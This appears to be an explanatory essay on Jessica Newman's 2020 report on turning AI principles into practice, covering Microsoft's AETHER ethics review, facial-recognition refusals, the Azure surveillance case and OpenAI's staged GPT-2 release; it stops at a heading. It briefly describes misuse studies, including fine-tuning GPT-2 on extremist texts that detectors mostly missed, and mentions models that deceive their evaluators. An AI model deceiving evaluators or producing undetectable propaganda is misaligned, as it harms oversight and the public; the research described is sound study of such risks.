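# Decision Points in AI Governance: Jessica Newman's 2020 report on putting AI principles into practice

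## What the report asked and how it set about answering

*Decision Points in AI Governance: Three Case Studies Explore Efforts to Operationalize AI Principles* is a 2020 report by Jessica Cussins Newman (now Jessica Newman) on how organizations put ethical statements about artificial intelligence into practice. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in early May 2020, when Newman was a research fellow there. According to her profile at CNAS, a think tank, she compares national AI strategies and looks for ways to hold organizations accountable for the AI they build or use. The report catalogues 35 efforts and studies three of them closely: Microsoft's AETHER Committee, an internal advisory body on AI ethics; OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in steps over nine months of 2019; and the AI Policy Observatory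 of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that then had 36 member countries.

This description of the report is based on three accounts from 2020. The blog post *Operationalising AI ethics* (2020) reprints Newman's summary and introduction, and later mentions of either refer to that text. VentureBeat interviewed Newman the week the report was published. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) condenses the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit.

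### From principles to practice

AI principles are published statements of goals for AI development, such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Companies, governments and civil-society groups have all written them. A typical set commits its signatories to "fair" AI without specifying what an engineer should do differently.

Newman's introduction divides the history of AI governance into three stages. From 2016 organizations wrote principles and national strategies, and by September 2019 at least 84 such documents existed. From 2018 researchers increasingly compared these documents and found eight recurring themes: safety and security, fairness, privacy, enough openness for people to understand a system's decisions, human control, accountability for results, professional responsibility among developers, and the promotion of human values. The third stage began in 2019, with tools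 and institutions meant to operationalize the principles, which means turning them into procedures, tools or rules that change what people do.

The stages overlap a good deal. The OECD adopted its own principles only in May 2019, and new sets kept appearing after Newman published. In the foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, put the total at over 180 "largely repetitive" sets. Gal also described organizations that had designed policies around the principles but had no clear idea what more to do with them, the problem Newman had set out to study.

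Newman argues that people broadly agree on what responsible AI should achieve, but much less on which practices and policies would achieve it. Whoever settles those first will have unusual influence, she says, because early choices tend to last. Decisions that look administrative, such as who sits on a committee or when a laboratory publishes a model, therefore matter more than they appear to. VentureBeat quotes the report's prediction of "major implications for decades to come."

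The premise that people agree on the "what" is weaker than it looks. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, cite a review of 84 documents in which no single principle appeared in all of them, though five themes appeared in more than half. They call the consensus "fragile", partly because the documents use different terms and partely because no law stops a country or company from switching to a more convenient set of principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, goes further and argues that words like "fairness" and "dignity" hide political disagreements that appear only when somebody tries to apply them. For example, a bank that promises fair lending software could approve equal shares of applicants from two groups, or it could apply one cut-off score to everybody. If the groups' scores differ, it cannot do both, so its engineers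 will have to decide what the bank meant by "fair".

If Mittelstadt is right, the line between "what" and "how" is blurred, but Newman's conclusion is stronger. The people who write the procedures would then be making ethical choices that the principles left unresolved, and early procedures would fix those choices in place too.

### What lock-in predicts

Newman's summary names three kinds of lock-in: technological, organizational and regulatory. Lock-in means that early choices persist because people build later ones on them. For example, engineers write software around the first tool they adopt. A company hires staff and sets reporting lines to fit its first review process. Legislators who need a definition quickly borrow one that already exists.

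Some evidence of regulatory lock-in appeared within a year. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, follows the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The Commission based the legal obligations it proposed for "high-risk" AI in 2020 on the guidelines' seven requirements, and Stix remarks that the guidelines were arguably among the main documents available to draw on. But Stix also found that clear shifts in government policy traceable to a set of principles were rare. Of the dozens of early documents, few shaped any law. Being first seems to help mainly when a nearby institution needs a text and has the power to use it.

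The lock-in claim is useful because it can be checked years later. If it holds, the arrangements Newman studied should have outlasted changes of leadership and commercial pressure, later rules should reuse their categories or wording, and abandoning them should have caused problems. For example, Microsoft's later internal rules should show the influence of the AETHER Committee, OpenAI and its competitors should have continued to release models in stages after GPT-2, and governments writing AI laws should have borrowed from the OECD. If an owner could drop an arrangement within a few years without having to change much else, that would be evidence against the claim.

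Survival alone is weak evidence, though, because useful things survive and so do harmless ones that nobody bothers to abolish. Stronger evidence would be a feature that people keep even though they wouldn't choose it if they were starting again.

### The catalogue and the three cases

The catalogue of 35 efforts covers tools, frameworks, standards and other initiatives for different points in the development of an AI system. VentureBeat also lists oversight boards and privacy regulation. Its examples of technical tools are IBM's explainable AI toolkit and Microsoft's InterpretML, which help developers see why a model produced a given output. Its examples of regulation are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy law.

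Work from the same period provides examples of the remaining kinds, though Newman may not have listed these particular ones. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a framework for internal audits. Before a company deploys a model, auditors check it against the company's own declared principles and analyze each way it could fail to meet them as a risk. The AETHER Committee is the obvious example of a board, though its role is only advisory. For standards, Mittelstadt mentions Ethically Aligned Design, an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE.

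Decision Points in AI Governance counts both InterpretML and European data protection law as ways of putting AI principles into practice, but they differ greatly in force. A company that ignores the law can expect a regulator to act, whereas a developer can ignore InterpretML without penalty.

Newman writes in her summary that she chose the three cases for their "scope, scale, and novelty". She based them partly on interviews with people inside the organizations, including Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, and OECD staff. The interviews gave her new material. According to VentureBeat, the report contained previously unpublished details of the AETHER Committee's structure and a new account of how the G20 countries came to endorse principles identical to the OECD's.

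A study of this design is useful for showing how a mechanism works, including who can raise a concern, who hears it, who decides, and what changes afterwards, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Mittelstadt had called for similar work a year earlier, urging "bottom-up" case studies and more access for researchers to commercial settings, although he had AI systems in mind and Newman studied institutions.

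The design cannot show that a mechanism works better than an alternative, because there is no Microsoft without a committee, or GPT-2 released all at once, to compare with what happened. Choosing cases for scale and novelty also excludes modest efforts and those that organizations quietly gave up, which could help explain why such efforts fail. Insiders have reasons to describe their own institutions favorably. There were also hardly any results to measure so early, since the OECD had launched its Observatory in February 2020, about three months before the report came out.

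Newman's summary lists "key drivers of success in developing an AI ethics committee", including support from executives and employees and working groups that mix disciplines. These suggestions are sensible, but we can't tell from one committee that had executive support whether the support made the difference. We would also need to look for a committee that had it and failed, or one that did well without it. Newman seems to have been aware of this problem, since VentureBeat reports that she stressed that each approach may not be an ideal model for others to copy, and Wright says she explained the drawbacks of all three.

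### The same question for developers

Morley and colleagues had asked the "what to how" question a year earlier for a different audience, looking for tools that programmers could use. They searched academic databases and the web, screened more than 1,000 results and reviewed 425 sources. They sorted the tools into a grid of five principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability) by seven stages of development, from the first business case to the monitoring of a live system.

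The tools were very unevenly spread. Nearly all those for beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, belonged to the planning stages. The most crowded part of the grid was explicability during testing, which had many statistical methods for explaining a model's decisions after the fact. Morley and colleagues suspect that explanation attracts so much work because it looks like a problem mathematics can solve, and they doubt that the methods give the people affected a meaningful explanation. They also found many of the tools hard to use. The two tools that VentureBeat names from Newman's catalogue of 35, IBM's and Microsoft's, are both explanation tools, which fits the pattern but is weak evidence about the whole list.

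The two studies differ on the main obstacle to putting AI principles into practice. Morley and colleagues think it is a shortage of usable methods. Yet they also cite interviews at five AI companies where developers knew that ethics mattered but their employers seemed to have given them no tools or methods. Better software would not have helped them much, because someone with authority has to choose a tool, give people time to use it, and be willing to delay a product because of the results. Newman's three cases address this institutional problem.

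### Principles without enforcement

Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks more than tools. He compares it with medicine, since most sets of AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and finds that medicine has supports AI development doesn't. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of care. They have a long professional history and tested methods for applying principles to cases. They also answer to malpractice law and to boards that can take away a license. Newman's work addresses the missing methods but does not by itself supply the missing accountability, because a company can run an excellent review procedure and then overrule the reviewers.

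Mittelstadt cites evidence that written codes of ethics have little effect on their own. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis across professions found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless organizations built it into their culture and actively enforced it. A company gives up nothing by signing up to a code, yet doing so improves its reputation and gives policymakers a reason to hold off on regulation. Principles can therefore replace accountability. Critics call this "ethics washing", a charge that Stix notes they direct mostly at industry.

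Newman replied, in the passage VentureBeat quotes, that organizations that stray from their stated intentions "may face backlash from employees, users, and the general public." She also expected the pressure to act on the principles to grow as they became more universal.

Mittelstadt had already considered this kind of pressure and found it too weak to rely on. He wrote that reputational risk works only while the public is paying attention and that employees who speak up often suffer personally for it, although he took some hope from protests by Google's staff. Vague promises weaken the pressure too, because people can object to a broken promise only if they can see it has been broken, and almost nothing clearly breaks a promise to be "fair".

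Newman's program does help her case here, because operationalizing a principle makes violations easier to catch. Once a company has committed to reviewing certain products before sale, an employee can point to a skipped review as a clear violation. The meta-analysis found that a code must be both built into daily work and enforced. Newman's program does the first, but on enforcement Mittelstadt had the stronger argument in 2020, because public anger is irregular and reaches only what the public can see.

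Law has since filled part of the gap. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026. Newman's colleagues on the team behind Berkeley's risk-management standards also came to favor legal requirements. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the team argued that such standards should be mandatory for developers of the most general models, and that regulators should have the authority and money to enforce them.

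### Newman's later work on standards

After describing other people's procedures, Newman helped write some herself. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is version 1.1 of a guide, first issued in 2023, for companies that build large general-purpose models. It adapts the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894.

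The guide is more specific than AI principles are. Its minimum steps include setting limits on tolerable risk, having testers attack the model to find dangerous capabilities, and revisiting the risk assessment at each decision on whether to proceed. Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they used. The recommended controls include staged release, which was the new practice in Newman's GPT-2 case. This is only weak evidence of lock-in, because Newman, who studied the practice in 2020, helped write the list.

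At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), including Newman, advised companies and governments on how to set these thresholds. They recommend leaving a margin of safety for what nobody can yet measure, and comparing a model's dangers with what people could already do without it. They prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now to setting exact ones after harm has occurred. Like the 2020 report, the paper uses case studies, but each of these takes a type of risk, such as models that deceive their evaluators, and works through how a developer might set a threshold for it.

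In February 2026 CLTC extended the approach to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Newman is one of six authors of the 67-page profile, alongside Nada Madkour, who now directs the center's AI Security Initiative, a post Newman previously held. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a six-level scale of autonomy, from direct human control to an agent whose user only watches. At the two highest levels, the profile calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and tighter management of permissions. Newman and her coauthors concede that many techniques for measuring the risks of agents remain immature. CLTC has no power to make companies follow the profile, and the coauthors also concede that competition may lead some to spend too little on managing these risks.

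## Microsoft's AETHER Committee: ethics review inside a company

Newman's first case is the AETHER Committee, which Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientist, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded in 2016. The name stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. According to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, the committee's members came from engineering, law, ethics and policy, and their job was to recommend how Microsoft should develop and sell AI.

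The committee had seven working groups when Newman studied it. According to Wright, staff in any department could raise a concern about AI through Ask AETHER, which he calls a phone line. The committee sent senior management written reports on these concerns.

### How a case reached the executives

In 2017 the working group on sensitive uses proposed criteria for deciding which AI projects needed special scrutiny before release. As *Aether Committee* gives them, a project qualifies if there is a significant probability that its use or misuse will:

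- cause a person significant physical or psychological injury;
- seriously affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as immigration status or access to credit, work, housing or health care;
- restrict human rights, such as privacy, freedom of movement or peaceful assembly.

The word "misuse" matters here, because it means a product team can't avoid review just by pointing to the product's intended purpose.

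Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the Sensitive Uses review after 2019, when the new Office of Responsible AI had begun to share the work with AETHER. An employee, often a salesperson talking to a customer, notices that a project meets one of the review criteria and reports it through a central submission tool. The report goes to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on the company's AI rules alongside a full-time job. The Champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to AETHER's Sensitive Uses working group. The hardest cases go to the main committee, which advises Microsoft's top executives, the Senior Leadership Team. Earlier, when AETHER ran the whole process, it often gave the executives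 several options and explained the tradeoffs of each.

The committee's role was advisory. In its training material on governance, Microsoft names the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant cases. In lesser cases, the line between advising and deciding was less strict. In the example Microsoft uses to teach the process, the working group itself ruled on each part of a customer's request. So AETHER's advice probably settled many ordinary cases, while the executives kept control of the largest ones, where they also had the most money at stake.

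### The police request and the prison

In April 2019 Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had refused to supply a California law enforcement agency with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras. Claims Journal reported that officers would have used it to compare the face of everyone they stopped with pictures of suspects. Microsoft had concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Smith added that the company had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, where its use would be limited and would make the prison safer.

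Microsoft's training example is very similar. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. AETHER's working group rejected the use at traffic stops as "premature". According to Biometric Update, Microsoft used the same word in 2023 about a request from a local police department in California. These are probably all one case, though Microsoft has not named the agency. If they are, the prison that Smith described only as American was part of the same agency's request, and is unlikely to have been a federal one.

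The criteria apply easily to the traffic stops. A false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, which affects a person's legal position and liberty. An armed officer who believes a driver is a wanted suspect may also injure someone. The software threatened women's and minorities' freedom from discrimination because it made more mistakes with them. The criteria also apply to the prison, where a mistake could affect how guards treat an inmate. All three proposals went to AETHER because they met the criteria. The criteria determine which projects get a review, and reviewers then judge each one.

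The setting made the difference because false matches are harder to check at a traffic stop than in a prison. Suppose one driver in 10,000 is wanted by the police and the software wrongly flags one innocent driver in 1,000. The police would get about ten false alarms for every wanted driver they stopped, and the officer at the roadside would have little time to check each alarm. Prison staff already know who the inmates are and can compare a doubtful match with other records.

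Even there, Microsoft agreed only to help design and develop a trial version. It required human control over the system, training for prison staff and regular feedback between the two sides, and the customer had to come back to Microsoft before using the technology for anything else. This is a good example of putting a principle into practice, because a salesperson could not have worked out from "fairness" alone which part of the request to accept and which to refuse.

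Microsoft later made the refusal a general rule. In June 2020, a month after Newman's report came out, Smith said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* describes a later revision to the code of conduct for the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The revised code prohibits police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on body cameras and dashcams, the use that AETHER had rejected.

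It is unclear how much the committee contributed to this. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft said its review process had helped form its internal view. But Smith made the 2020 announcement during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that IBM had already said it would leave the business and that Amazon had suspended sales to police the day before. Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the companies' action, "as little and as late as it may be", but criticized Microsoft for supporting a California bill that the group thought would expand police surveillance. Outside pressure probably explains the timing, while the earlier review may explain why Microsoft had a position ready.

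### "This committee has teeth"

In April 2018, Horvitz told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that "this committee has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off." In other sales, he said, Microsoft had put limits in the terms, such as a ban on using a product for face recognition. GeekWire asked the company for details and received a general statement about the committee's purpose.

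The police case supports Horvitz's claim. So does a case Smith mentioned at Stanford, in which Microsoft declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House had rated "not free". But Microsoft chose which refusals to talk about, and it has not published a record of the committee's decisions. It could have published many more cases while respecting customers' right to confidentiality, since the training example gives the request, the ruling and the conditions without naming anybody.

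The lack of a record matters most for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to rebuild the US Defense Department's cloud computing. In October 2018, a group that identified itself as Microsoft employees published a letter urging the company not to bid. They argued that under Microsoft's published guidelines, its AI ethics committee should review the project. Microsoft said that it could not verify who had written the letter and that it had already submitted its bid, according to CRN's *Employees To Microsoft*. Microsoft won the contract in 2019.

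According to Wright's summary of Newman, Microsoft's defense was that nothing in its AI principles ruled out military work, provided the systems were safe, reliable and accountable. AETHER never published an objection, though it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee opposed the bid and lost, asked for safeguards and got them, or had no serious objection. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 during a legal fight with Amazon, so the cancellation doesn't settle the question either.

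In 2019, employees who wanted Microsoft to drop a $480 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army also complained in a letter that the review process was "opaque to Microsoft workers, and clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development." Gizmodo, which reported the letter, added that most employees apparently did not know what principles AETHER applied. In calling the process too weak, the employees assumed that the committee should have stopped the contract, although Microsoft had never promised to refuse military work. Their complaint about opacity is harder to answer, because Ask AETHER let employees send concerns to the committee but did not require anyone to tell the workforce what happened next.

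AETHER had the executive backing, staff participation and mix of disciplines that Newman recommends, yet Wright concludes that its "true impact is still to be seen". A committee needs executive backing to be heard, which makes it dependent on the people whose deals it may have to oppose.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which proposed a framework for internal audits, acknowledges that auditors on the payroll share an interest with the organization they audit, which makes objectivity difficult. Independent reviewers are the obvious remedy, but they would not see the plans and records that a company shows only to insiders.

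In late March 2019, Google announced an advisory council of eight people from outside the company, including Luciano Floridi, a coauthor of Morley's study of ethics tools. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. The members were more independent than AETHER's, but no product reviews went through them, so Google could drop the council without changing anything else.

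### What outlasted the committee's authority

AETHER lost most of its operating role early on. In 2019 it helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the Sensitive Uses review. Natasha Crampton, formerly AETHER's chief counsel, now leads the office. Her staff and AETHER's experts wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which sets binding rules for Microsoft's product teams.

The committee turned to advising on new problems. According to *Aether Committee*, the committee assembles experts for weeks or months to examine a technology before release, as it did for early versions of GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. An earlier AETHER project developed ways to certify the origin of photographs and videos, which contributed to an industry standard for labeling media.

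Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that the committee has since become less prominent. It lists those who oversee responsible AI as a council of executives led by Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, then division leaders, the Champs and a board committee, and AETHER is not among them. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI also started its own program to examine new capabilities that formal policy does not yet cover, which sounds much like AETHER's remaining job.

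The criteria have lasted much better. On his website, Horvitz calls them "remarkably stable" since 2017, and his 2018 lecture supports this. In it, he listed human rights violations, death or serious injury, and the denial of resources and services among the possible misuses of AI. The 2026 criteria cover the same harms, though the category about services now includes legal status and life opportunities more generally.

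The criteria's survival gives some support to Newman's lock-in argument. Microsoft has trained staff to use them, built a submission tool around them and accumulated precedents under them. It now uses the Sensitive Uses program as an early indicator of which products may count as "high-risk" under new laws. However, the criteria also survived a rewrite of the Responsible AI Standard over the past year, in which more than 80 employees took part. They may have lasted simply because they are broad and sensible, and nothing suggests that Microsoft would choose different ones if it were starting again.

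The review has also grown. Microsoft counts more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the total. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomy in office work. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, as in the police request.

These numbers measure how much work the reviewers did, not how often a review changed a decision. The count would be the same whether Microsoft had approved all 450 projects unchanged or refused half of them, and its account of the program gives no figure for refusals. A useful record would show how many projects went ahead unchanged, went ahead with conditions or stopped, and how often executives rejected the reviewers' advice. Even that would miss projects that employees never proposed because they expected a refusal, and projects that nobody submitted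 for review.

One of the report's case studies covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. It went through a Sensitive Uses review because it acts on a user's behalf. Its developers made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. That is a sensible safeguard, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the reviewers demanded it or the developers had already planned it.

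### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025 Microsoft faced a serious case that its internal checks had missed. Fortune later summarized an Associated Press investigation from early that year, which found that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find further facts. In May it announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) also acknowledged that the company could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

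On August 6 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second inquiry under the law firm Covington & Burling and found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On September 25 it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian and explained that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

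That explanation is only partly convincing, because the second inquiry did not open the ministry's files either. It used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, so the company already had at least some of the evidence. The investigators seem to have learned what to look for from the Guardian's more precise allegations.

The Sensitive Uses review was poorly suited to catching this. A review starts when an employee recognizes a risky AI project, usually before release, but a customer can buy ordinary storage, put almost anything in it, and change what it does after the sale. Microsoft's public accounts of the episode do not mention AETHER or a Sensitive Uses review, so it is unclear whether anyone submitted the work for one.

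Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026, according to Davies and Abraham's Guardian report, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). The Decoder objected that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and that Microsoft had left out staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts and clearer guidance for staff on when to escalate a concern. It had already opened Trusted Technology Review, a channel where employees can report concerns anonymously. Ask AETHER had given staff a way to raise concerns years earlier, so another channel will help only if employees know what customers are doing and trust the company to act. The most relevant change is a commitment to review sensitive work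 periodically as its scope or the political situation changes. A check before the sale could not have accounted for later changes, although Microsoft's reviewers still won't be able to see what a customer stores.

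## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Newman's second case concerns a decision by OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, about when to release its GPT-2 model. OpenAI made this decision in public, whereas Microsoft's committee did most of its work out of public view.

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in a similar style. It was impressive for early 2019 but unreliable, and sometimes described impossible events such as fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical subjects.

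OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but published only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who had them run and modify the model. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

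### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or learned numbers, in each. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. OpenAI released the versions from smallest to largest, although Wright's summary of Newman's report seems to reverse the order.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI did or learned before the next release |
|---|---|---|
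| February 14 | 124 million | Discussed publication norms with other AI organizations; watched online forums, where talk of misuse had declined by May |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger models with outside researchers; spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| August 20 | 774 million | Learned that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible; built a detector with about 95% accuracy |
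| November | 1.5 billion | None: this was the full model |

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, not to release the model in stages. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes staged release as a change of position in May. By November, OpenAI was calling it "our original staged release plan". This matters to anyone who wants to copy the method, because OpenAI announced its partnerships and most of its tests after the public argument had begun.

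### What OpenAI did between releases

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of the staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so they were assessing their own employer's decision.

As part of the process, OpenAI did threat modeling, which means working out who might misuse a system and what they could do with it. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three groups: people with few skills, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious; people who could program well enough to build a spam tool; and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones. OpenAI could learn about the first two groups by reading public forums. It knew little about the third, which had the most resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2.

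OpenAI found people on the forums discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues think media coverage of the February announcement prompted the discussion. If so, the warning itself attracted some people interested in misuse. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reassuring about amateurs and spammers but is little evidence about governments, several of which had experimented with GPT-2.

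OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon studied biases in the text, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect it. The standard agreement prohibited commercial use and required partners to provide an update every four weeks. Partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and needed its approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This gave OpenAI a narrow veto over research that was supposed to inform its own release decision.

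Contact with other developers had mixed results. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages. Connor Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2 at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. But Solaiman and colleagues were "largely unable" to find out how far other replications had progressed, because laboratories usually keep unpublished work private.

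### Tests on readers and detectors

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its first paragraph or two. Each of the three larger versions wrote 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time and the two largest versions' articles credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. OpenAI had reported a wider gap in August, when 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones. Because Kreps and McCain picked the best samples, their results show what a propagandist with a human editor could get, rather than what GPT-2 usually wrote.

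A second survey replaced hand-picking with a script that screened out obvious flaws, such as stray advertisements. Readers scored more of the output for clarity, accuracy and believability. The combined scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

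The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. But this reasoning compares each model with the last one released, so every release raises the baseline for the next. The total rise in score from the 355-million-parameter version to the full model was more than four times the rise in the final step, and a developer that released enough intermediate sizes could make every step look small. A limit set in advance, like the risk thresholds Newman helped develop in 2025, would avoid this problem.

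OpenAI tested its best detector on 5,000 passages from the web and 5,000 by GPT-2, and it classified about 95% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A detector with that accuracy would still raise many false alarms on a website where machines write few of the posts. If they wrote one post in 100, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would wrongly flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it caught. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

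Detectors also did worse on text from adapted versions of the model. The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist manifestos, Islamic State speeches, and Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly reproduced their positions, though the white supremacist copy once called for the destruction of Christianity. Grover's detector missed most of this text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be good grounds for suspicion. The researchers measured words and topics in about 50 samples from each copy and did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

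### The dispute over withholding the model

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In reactions collected by Packt Hub, machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that its approach was the "opposite of open" and that it was spreading fear and obstructing science. AI researcher Mark Riedl thought the work was good, but that withholding the model made it look more important and prevented others from replicating it.

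The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

Some researchers called the release a betrayal of peer review, according to VentureBeat. Their complaint was a good one because holding back the full model makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate, as Newman acknowledges. OpenAI's partnerships only partly solved this, because OpenAI chose the partners and had a say in what they published.

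Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Cohen argued that large language models were the best tools for recognizing their own text. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, outperformed one of equal capacity based on GPT-2. Since May, OpenAI had also offered large collections of samples from all four models, so outsiders could train detectors on the full model's text without having the model. But Cohen was right that withholding the larger models hindered work on countermeasures, because outsiders could not adapt those models and study the results. The Middlebury tests suggest that this was the harder problem.

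Newman's example of a delayed benefit is a doctor at Imperial College London. As Wright retells it, the doctor adapted GPT-2 in 24 hours to write scientific abstracts, and could have done so much earlier if OpenAI had released the whole model at once. The delay seems to have done little harm, since it lasted nine months at most and developers were already using the smaller versions. By July, for example, TabNine had built a tool that completes programmers' code. The doctor's example also supports OpenAI's caution, because software that writes convincing abstracts can write them for studies that nobody carried out.

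According to VentureBeat, Newman replies to the critics that OpenAI deserves credit for encouraging developers to think about the ethical implications of releasing a model. This doesn't refute the charge of publicity-seeking, because a publicity stunt could have had the same effect. But the effect on other developers matters more than OpenAI's motives, and Grover's release and Leahy's change of mind provide some evidence of it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had achieved little for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

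In her summary, Newman also draws lessons about documenting risks and keeping in touch with users. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2, a short document describing a model's uses and known flaws. For the section on bias, staff collected and sorted at least 100 continuations of each test phrase and found, among other things, that GPT-2 tended to describe a "criminal" as a man. OpenAI also listed the 1,000 websites that supplied most of the training data. Other developers can document their models this way without accepting the case for delay, because the documentation would have been just as useful if OpenAI had released all four models on the same day.

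### How much time the delay bought

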